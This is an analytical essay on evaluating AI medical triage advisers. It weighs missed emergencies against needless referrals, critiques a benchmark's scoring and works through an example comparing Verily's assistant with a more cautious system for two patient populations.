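The ranges cover every possible split of the over-referred treat-here patients between "refer today" and "refer now". Claude's 51 unnecessary emergency referrals add a penalty of 102, its four refer-today patients kept at the clinic add 20, and its 19 over-referred patients add between 19 and 57. The average penalty across the 200 patients is therefore 0.71 to 0.90. This is lower than Llama 3.3 70B's whatever the split, so the published winner is wrong. The error does not look self-serving, since Gabriel founded the company behind Iyawo, a Claude-based triage product used in Nigerian clinics.

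The failure labels have the same problem. Gabriel and Olawuyi define "conservative escalation bias" as rarely sending emergencies home while treating at most 30% of treat-here patients locally. They give this label to Claude and Llama 3.3 70B, even though the models treated 52.5% and 77.5% of those patients locally. They also label Llama 3.3 70B as systematically downgrading emergencies, though it downgraded none. By their own definitions, Claude has no failure mode, so the claim that every model fails in at least one way does not hold. Llama 3.3 70B's only failure mode is an unstable middle category, and Llama 3.1 8B's is downgrading emergencies. The definitions are also lenient, since Claude meets none of the three even though it sent 51 of 60 refer-today patients as emergencies.

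The main text gives only one entry from each of the other two matrices and leaves the rest to an appendix, but the published totals limit what the missing entries can be. Under the matrix for full hospitals, always answering "refer today" had an average penalty of 1.33 per patient. That policy mislabels all 100 emergencies, so if that figure is right, the penalty for each of those errors was at most 2.7. The penalty for sending a treat-here patient as an emergency was 8. The matrix therefore treats an unnecessary emergency referral for uncomplicated malaria as about three times as bad as delaying a patient with meningitis. Few clinicians would agree with that if asked directly, and it is why a model that downgraded 77 emergencies could win.

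The highest weights, 20 in the balanced matrix and 50 in the emergency-focused one, apply to emergencies labelled "treat here". No model made that error, so the weights that experts would probably argue about most had no effect on the ranking of the models. Under the emergency-focused matrix, Claude scored worse than a policy of referring everyone. It referred every emergency and made fewer unnecessary referrals than that policy, so the worse score can only have come from the four refer-today patients it kept at the clinic.

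The case mix matters as much as the weights. Half the test patients are emergencies, a proportion that the first version attributes to real visits and the second to deliberate over-sampling. Suppose instead that of 1,000 patients, 20 are emergencies, 180 need referral today and 800 can be treated at the clinic. With the same error rates and the balanced matrix, Llama 3.1 8B would have the lowest weighted error per patient, at 0.60–0.68, against 0.70–1.06 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.75–1.51 for Claude. It would still fail to refer about 15 of the 20 emergencies immediately, so a weight of 8 is too low for anyone who finds that unacceptable.

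The best argument for an expert matrix is that its weights are published, so readers can check the sums, find the entry that leads to a bad result and argue for a different number. But Gabriel and Olawuyi call their weights illustrative, and one author set the reference answers for all 200 cases without a panel of physicians. Their results show that the choice of weights can decide which model ranks first, though they are a poor guide to which model a Nigerian clinic should use.

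### Asking patients

Patients pay the fares, lose the wages and suffer the consequences of a missed emergency, so they have a strong claim to decide how the two errors are weighted against each other. Newgard and colleagues list ambulance staff, doctors, nurses, administrators, researchers and representatives of stakeholder organisations as members of the American trauma guideline panel, but they do not list patients. The panel also considered survey responses from 3,958 ambulance clinicians. An earlier panel included people from the car industry.

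An interviewer could ask the question that Wynants and colleagues suggest by describing the pregnant woman's symptoms and saying: "Some women with this headache go to hospital. One has a dangerous illness and gets treatment in time. The others lose a day and the fare for nothing. How many others would be too many?" Someone who would accept at most 20 is using a cost ratio of 20:1.

Answers like this include burdens that an economist would probably miss, such as finding someone to look after the other children. But people may not know how dangerous the illness is, as Denecke and Gabarron's survey suggests for headaches with disturbed vision. The interviewer therefore has to explain what untreated pre-eclampsia does and how much the local hospital can help, and this explanation can influence the answer.

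Observing people's choices instead of asking them leaves the same problem, because a family that turns down a referral may think the trip isn't worth it or may have no money for the bus. One way to separate the two is to ask each person the question twice, the second time supposing that someone else pays the fare and replaces the lost wages. Suppose a mother would accept 10 unnecessary trips to catch one emergency in the first case and 40 in the second. The probability of an emergency above which she would want a referral then falls from 9.1% to 2.4%. The lower figure is closer to how she values her child's safety, and the difference shows how much poverty affects her choices.

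A coach could also ask each user for her priorities. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system either ask for priorities before giving advice or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. Asking respects differences between people, but a frightened user may choose whatever priorities lead to the answer she hopes for, as the man with double vision did when he worded his question to ChatGPT. It seems safer to agree on the ratio with a group of users beforehand and have the coach ask each person only for facts, such as the distance to the hospital and whether she can pay for the journey.

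### Should poorer users have a higher threshold?

The threshold formula from the previous section, c/(eH), makes the equity problem concrete. Poor access raises the burden of the trip (c) and can raise the harm of an untreated emergency (H). It can also lower the share of that harm which care prevents (e), if the hospital lacks drugs or the patient arrives too late. Here are some invented but plausible values:

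| | Lives near a good hospital | Remote and poor | Remote and poor, trip paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of the trip (c) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Harm if untreated (H) | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Share averted (e) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Threshold | 2.2% | 6.7% | 2.2% |

In this example the threshold triples from 2.2%, so a woman with a 4% chance of an emergency should go to hospital if she lives in town but stay home if she lives in the remote village. The threshold would have stayed at 2.2% if H had tripled along with c and the hospital had been just as good.

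The argument for the higher threshold is that it serves the woman in the village. Take 100 villagers, each with a 4% risk of an emergency. If they all travel, the trips do 600 units of harm and the four emergencies do another 240 that the hospital can't prevent, for a total of 840. If they all stay home, the total is 600. Giving them the town's advice for the sake of equality would leave them worse off on average, and a family that has borrowed money for an unnecessary trip may have none left for a real emergency.

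The argument against local weights is that they reflect poverty and poor services. The trip is weighted at 6 because there is no bus and the family is poor, and the hospital averts only 60% of the harm because it is underfunded. These failures lead the formula to favor advice to stay home. Four in every 100 villagers given that advice have an emergency that would have got a woman in town to hospital, yet the evaluation marks the advice as correct. A health ministry reading the results would see that the coach makes few errors but would not see that the village needs transport.

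The choice of units can also determine whether poor patients get a lower or a higher threshold. An evaluator who measures the trip in dollars may find that it costs poor patients less, because they lose less in wages, and set a lower threshold for them. The same trip costs them far more when measured in days of income. If the evaluator also measures H by lost earnings, a poor person's death counts for less than a rich person's. Both c and H should therefore measure harm to the person, as she or people like her would judge it.

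The local threshold is the better basis for advice, provided that it includes only burdens the user herself bears, because the town's threshold ignores the difficulty of her trip. But the evaluation should also report what the coach would have advised at the town's threshold. Suppose 200 of 10,000 remote users have risks between 2.2% and 6.7%, averaging 4%. About eight of them have emergencies that the coach would have referred in town. The evaluator should report those eight as missed because of poor access, separately from emergencies missed through bad judgement. One remedy, shown in the last column of the table, is to pay for the trip, which brings the village's threshold back to 2.2% even though the hospital is no better.

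American trauma care already works similarly. Sasser and colleagues say that local services should adapt the guidelines to their circumstances, but the 5% target is the same everywhere, so poor access shows up as under-triage. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* lists a lack of nearby trauma centres among the suspected causes of high under-triage rates.

A full hospital may have to turn people away, and the health authority may decide to send it fewer patients. If the coach's threshold reflects that decision, a woman who reads "you can wait" will think the advice is based only on her headache, when it also depends on the number of beds. A health authority that needs to ration care should do so openly, and the coach should tell users that local capacity affects its advice.

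Recommending that a patient stay home need not be false reassurance. The coach can tell the woman with a 4% risk that about 1 in 25 people with her symptoms have something dangerous, that the hospital could treat it, and which changes mean she should go there at once. It can then offer a call from a nurse in the morning. If she decides that the trip is too much, she does so knowing the risk. She could not make that informed choice if the coach had instead told her that headaches are common in hot weather.

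### Who decides, and how to ask

In the method Yamin and colleagues recommend, local clinicians choose the cost ratio. Clinicians can estimate H and e well because they know what untreated illness does and what their own hospital can prevent. They see late arrivals and crowded waiting rooms, but they don't see a family sell a goat to pay for an unnecessary trip. Families should therefore estimate c and make the final judgement about how many unnecessary trips are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency.

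Developers should not choose the weights for their own products. *IyawoBench v2.0* had a different winner under each of its three matrices, so anyone who picks the matrix after seeing the results can pick the winner. The evaluator should publish the weights and the names of the people who chose them before running the test.

Inviting underserved users to interviews through the app reaches only those who already have a phone and trust the coach. Interviewers should also look for people who declined a referral or set out for care but never arrived, and speak to them aloud in their own language. They should include families who lost someone after a delay and families who paid for a trip they did not need, because each group has experienced one of the two errors.

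The people the evaluator asks will probably disagree, and an average can hide this. If half of a village would accept 5 unnecessary trips per emergency and the other half 50, the average is 27.5, which nobody chose. The evaluator should test the coach at both ratios. If one coach is better than another at both ratios, the village can choose it without settling the disagreement.

The weights also need a review date. *'Endless variation on a theme'*, an analysis of trauma triage tools, found that none explicitly defined its intended trade-off. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several British ambulance services revised their tools to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and those tools stayed in use after the pressure eased. A threshold that made sense while the nearest clinic was closed could likewise remain in an AI coach long after the clinic reopens.

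## A worked evaluation with numbers

Suppose a clinic network wants to offer patients a coach that tells them whether a symptom can wait, and is choosing between Verily's assistant and a more cautious system. The error counts for Verily's assistant are real. Everything else is illustrative, including the cautious system, the two patient populations and the relative weights given to each type of error. The calculations assume that users follow the advice, because Verily tested only the advice.

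### Step 1: Replace the test's case mix

More than half of Verily's cases were urgent, because the researchers needed enough urgent cases to estimate how often the assistant missed one. Patwardhan warns that this mix does not represent any real setting and recommends reweighting the results. To do that, the evaluator keeps the error rates within each level of care the same and changes the share of people at each level.

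This example assumes that of every 1,000 users who mention a symptom, 20 need urgent care, 380 need a clinician soon and 600 can look after themselves. Any such split is a rough guess. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) used 45 real posts from an online forum, of which 2 described emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care problems, but people who ask strangers for medical advice are probably sicker than people who mention a symptom while planning meals.

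Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues (2026), in *From Advice to Action*, studied 1,470 adults who used the Ada symptom checker through a Portuguese hospital network's app. The checker advised 13% of them to seek emergency care, 43% to see a primary care doctor the same day or within four hours, and 12% to use self-care or a pharmacy. These figures describe the checker's advice rather than what users needed, and the researchers had told users not to use it in an emergency. Counting the 43% as urgent would raise the urgent share from 13% to 55%, so the evaluator has to define the urgency levels before estimating the share of patients at each.

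*A Data-Driven Framework for Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes from Nationwide Triage Data* offers a less arbitrary method. It sorts 50,000 assessments from Germany's out-of-hours medical services into 514 groups of similar cases and produces one vignette per group. Each vignette is weighted by the size of its group, so a tester can count how many real assessments an error represents. The vignettes still over-represent women and people aged 14 to 49. A coach's developer could build weighted vignettes from its own conversations in the same way.

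With the assumed mix, Verily's error rates give these results:

| Error | In Verily's test | Rate (95% interval) | Per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case not sent to immediate care | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 1.4 |
| Non-urgent case told to stay home | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 70 |
| Non-urgent case sent to immediate care | 17 of 305 | 5.6% (3.3–8.8%) | 21 |
| Self-care case sent to a clinician | 23 of 59 | 39.0% (26.5–52.6%) | 234 |
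| Self-care case sent to immediate care | 0 of 59 | 0% (0–6.1%) | 0 |

In the test, 96% of the cases that the assistant sent to immediate care were urgent. Among the 1,000 users, it would send about 40 to immediate care, of whom 19 (47%) would need it.

The new mix also changes one of Verily's results. The assistant passed its 30% over-triage limit in the test, but among the 1,000 users it would over-triage about 255 of the 980 without an urgent problem, or 26%, with a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 34%. Verily requires the whole interval to lie below the limit, so with this mix the assistant would have failed all three tests.

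### Step 2: Compare it with a more cautious system

The cautious system misses 2% of urgent cases and sends 15% of non-urgent ones to immediate care. If it is otherwise identical to Verily's assistant, it would miss 0.4 urgent cases and cause 57 needless urgent trips among the same 1,000 users. That is 0.98 fewer missed cases and 36 more needless trips than with Verily's assistant, so the cautious system is the better choice only if missing one urgent case is worse than about 37 needless urgent trips.

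The break-even figure is the product of two ratios:

break-even = (non-urgent users / urgent users) × (rise in needless trip rate / fall in miss rate)

The break-even here is 380/20 × 9.4/4.9, or 19 × 1.92. The 19 depends only on the mix of users and the 1.92 only on the two systems, so a reader who assumes a different mix can replace the 19. Kopka and colleagues' forum posts contain 15 non-emergencies for every emergency, which would put the break-even at 29.

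A network that adopted the 32:1 ratio implied by England's cancer referral threshold would choose Verily's assistant by a narrow margin. With the forum mix, it would choose the cautious system.

The comparison also depends on the two systems making the same other errors. Suppose the cautious system wrongly kept home only 10% of non-urgent users, or 38 people instead of 70. If each of those errors is as bad as a needless urgent trip, its 32 fewer errors nearly offset its 36 extra trips, and the break-even falls from 37 to about 4. A cautious system will probably make fewer errors of this kind, so an evaluator who leaves them out is likely to underrate it.

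### Step 3: Repeat it for people who come late

Suppose the network also serves a remote district where people put off care. Of every 1,000 users there, assume 100 need urgent care, 500 need a clinician soon and 400 can look after themselves.

Studies of community health workers suggest that a much higher urgent share is plausible. In *Quality of Sick Child-Care Delivered by Community Health Workers in Tanzania* (Baynes, Mboya and colleagues, 2018), experts re-examined 300 sick children whom village workers had seen and found a danger sign in 19%, even though the study had excluded children with convulsions, children who could not drink and others who needed immediate referral. In *Testing a simplified tool and training package*, a study from the Democratic Republic of Congo, 37 of 152 children (24%) had a danger sign. These were sick children whose families had sought help, and some danger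 signs, such as wasting, are not emergencies, so this example assumes a lower share, 10%, for a coach's users.

| Per 1,000 late-arriving users | Verily's assistant | Cautious system |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Needless urgent trips | 28 | 75 |

The cautious system now prevents 4.9 misses and causes 47 needless trips, so the break-even falls to about 10 needless trips per miss prevented. If one miss counts as much as 20 needless trips, the network should give Verily's assistant to its general users and the cautious system to the late arrivals.

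When asked about their priorities, people may compare an untreated illness with a trip instead of comparing the two errors. If care prevents all the harm from the illness, the cautious system is better when the untreated illness is at least 38 times as bad as the trip for general users, or 11 times as bad for late arrivals. If the local hospital can prevent only half the harm, these thresholds double to 75 and 21.

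Suppose a villager considers the untreated illness 15 times as bad as the trip. She should prefer the cautious system if the hospital is good, and Verily's assistant if the hospital can prevent only half the harm from the illness.

The late arrivals' error rates are also taken from the test, where every simulated patient's record included a recent medical visit. Patwardhan notes that the rates may differ if the cases within a level differ. If Verily's assistant missed 12% of the late arrivals' urgent cases and the cautious system still missed 2%, the break-even would drop from 10 to about 5.

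### Step 4: Add the uncertainty

The break-even of 37 is less precise than it looks because the interval for the assistant's miss rate runs from 4.6% to 9.8%. At the lower end, the cautious system prevents 0.5 misses per 1,000 users and the break-even is 69. At the upper end, it prevents 1.6 misses and the break-even is 23.

The rates of needless trips are uncertain too, and so would be the cautious system's own figures. Suppose Verily had tested it on the same number of cases. Fieller's method, which gives an interval for the ratio of two uncertain numbers, then puts the break-even between about 16 and 93 for general users and between 4 and 25 for late arrivals. Whether the evaluator can name a winner depends on the cost ratio:

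| Cost ratio | General users | Late arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | Verily's assistant | Unclear |
| 20:1 | Unclear | Unclear |
| 50:1 | Unclear | Cautious system |
| 100:1 | Cautious system | Cautious system |

The results therefore do not justify the split decision at 20:1 in step 3. The best estimates still favour a different system for each population, but the test was too small to be confident about either. *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) suggests collecting more data before changing practice when the benefit of each option is this uncertain, partly because a premature switch can cause irreversible harm.

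More urgent cases would help, but the test most needs more self-care cases. Verily's test had only 59, representing 600 of the 1,000 general users. The assistant sent none of the 59 to immediate care, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.1%, or 36 needless trips per 1,000 users. Added to the 21 from non-urgent users, that would give Verily's assistant as many needless trips as the cautious system, which would then be better at every cost ratio. This assumes that the cautious system sends no self-care users to immediate care. The intervals above leave out the uncertainty about self-care cases. If the evaluator ran 300 self-care cases and the assistant sent none to immediate care, the upper limit would fall from 36 trips to 7.

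### Step 5: Publish the results

This is what the network should publish for its general users, with numbers per 1,000 users and error rates in brackets. The last two columns show the simple policies that plots of net benefit usually include, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) notes:

| 20 urgent, 380 non-urgent, 600 self-care | Verily's assistant | Cautious system | Send everyone to immediate care | Tell everyone to stay home |
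|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 1.4 (6.9%) | 0.4 (2%) | 0 | 20 (100%) |
| Severe under-triage: urgent cases told to stay home | 0.05 (0.2%) | 0.05 (0.2%) | 0 | 20 (100%) |
| Non-urgent cases told to stay home | 70 (18.4%) | 70 (18.4%) | 0 | 380 (100%) |
| Non-urgent cases sent to immediate care | 21 (5.6%) | 57 (15%) | 380 (100%) | 0 |
| Self-care cases sent to a clinician | 234 (39%) | 234 (39%) | 0 | 0 |
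| Self-care cases sent to immediate care | 0 | 0 | 600 (100%) | 0 |
| Best at cost ratios | 1.1 to 37 | 37 to 2,300 | Above 2,300 | Below 1.1 |

The late arrivals need their own table:

| 100 urgent, 500 non-urgent, 400 self-care | Verily's assistant | Cautious system | Send everyone to immediate care | Tell everyone to stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases missed | 6.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 100 |
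| Severe under-triage: urgent cases told to stay home | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 100 |
| Non-urgent cases told to stay home | 92 | 92 | 0 | 500 |
| Non-urgent cases sent to immediate care | 28 | 75 | 500 | 0 |
| Self-care cases sent to a clinician | 156 | 156 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-care cases sent to immediate care | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Best at cost ratios | 0.3 to 10 | 10 to 410 | Above 410 | Below 0.3 |

The second table has no error rates in brackets because nobody measured them for this group. In a real report, the evaluator would test the systems on cases from each group and print the rates with their intervals, or print "not measured". Patwardhan states that Verily did no formal demographic bias audit, so its report would have many "not measured" entries.

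The bottom row of each table counts only missed urgent cases and needless urgent trips. It therefore understates the harm of telling everyone to stay home, which would also leave 380 general users without an appointment they need.

Readers can now look up the result for their own cost ratio instead of accepting the evaluator's. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) argues for averaging performance over only the thresholds that matter in practice, such as 5% to 20%, or cost ratios from 19:1 down to 4:1. For general users, Verily's assistant has the better estimate throughout that range. For late arrivals, the lead changes at about 10:1, in the middle of the range, so an average would hide the choice the network has to make.

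### Signs of a misleading report

Some of these signs make a system look safer than it is, and others make it look more dangerous.

- The report has an emergency error rate but no count of different emergencies. The abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the 52% under-triage rate without mentioning that it comes from four vignettes.
- The confidence interval is very narrow because the researchers ran the same cases many times. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, report that models detected 100% of emergencies, with an interval of 98.2% to 100%. Their test set contained two emergencies, which ten models judged ten times each. Two successes in two independent cases give an interval that starts at 16%.
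- Accuracy went up because the system advises less care. When Kopka and colleagues ran 22 ChatGPT models ten times per case and kept the least urgent answer, average accuracy rose by four percentage points. But GPT-5 with reasoning had missed an emergency in 3 of its 20 attempts, all on the same case. Keeping its least urgent answer would cut its emergency accuracy from 85% to 50%.
- The only safety figure counts over-triage as safe. Kopka and Feufel include such a measure in SCARF alongside several others, but on its own it gives a perfect score to a coach that sends everyone to hospital.
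- The error rate covers only cases on which all the physicians agreed. On those cases, Verily's assistant missed 1.0% of urgent cases. Set beside the cautious system's 2% on all cases, that figure would make Verily's assistant look better on both errors.
- People who stayed home are missing from the results. Cotte and colleagues report that the share of users with an appropriate level of care rose from 29.8% in their original plans to 64.4% in what they did. The reviewing physicians could not judge the 50 users known to have managed at home, because they had no clinical notes, and the researchers did not know what another 749 users did. False reassurance would mostly be found in those two groups.
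- The ranking comes from a single set of cases. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models*, compared 12 symptom checkers on the 45 traditional vignettes and on 45 real forum posts. NHS 111 rose from eighth place to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh.
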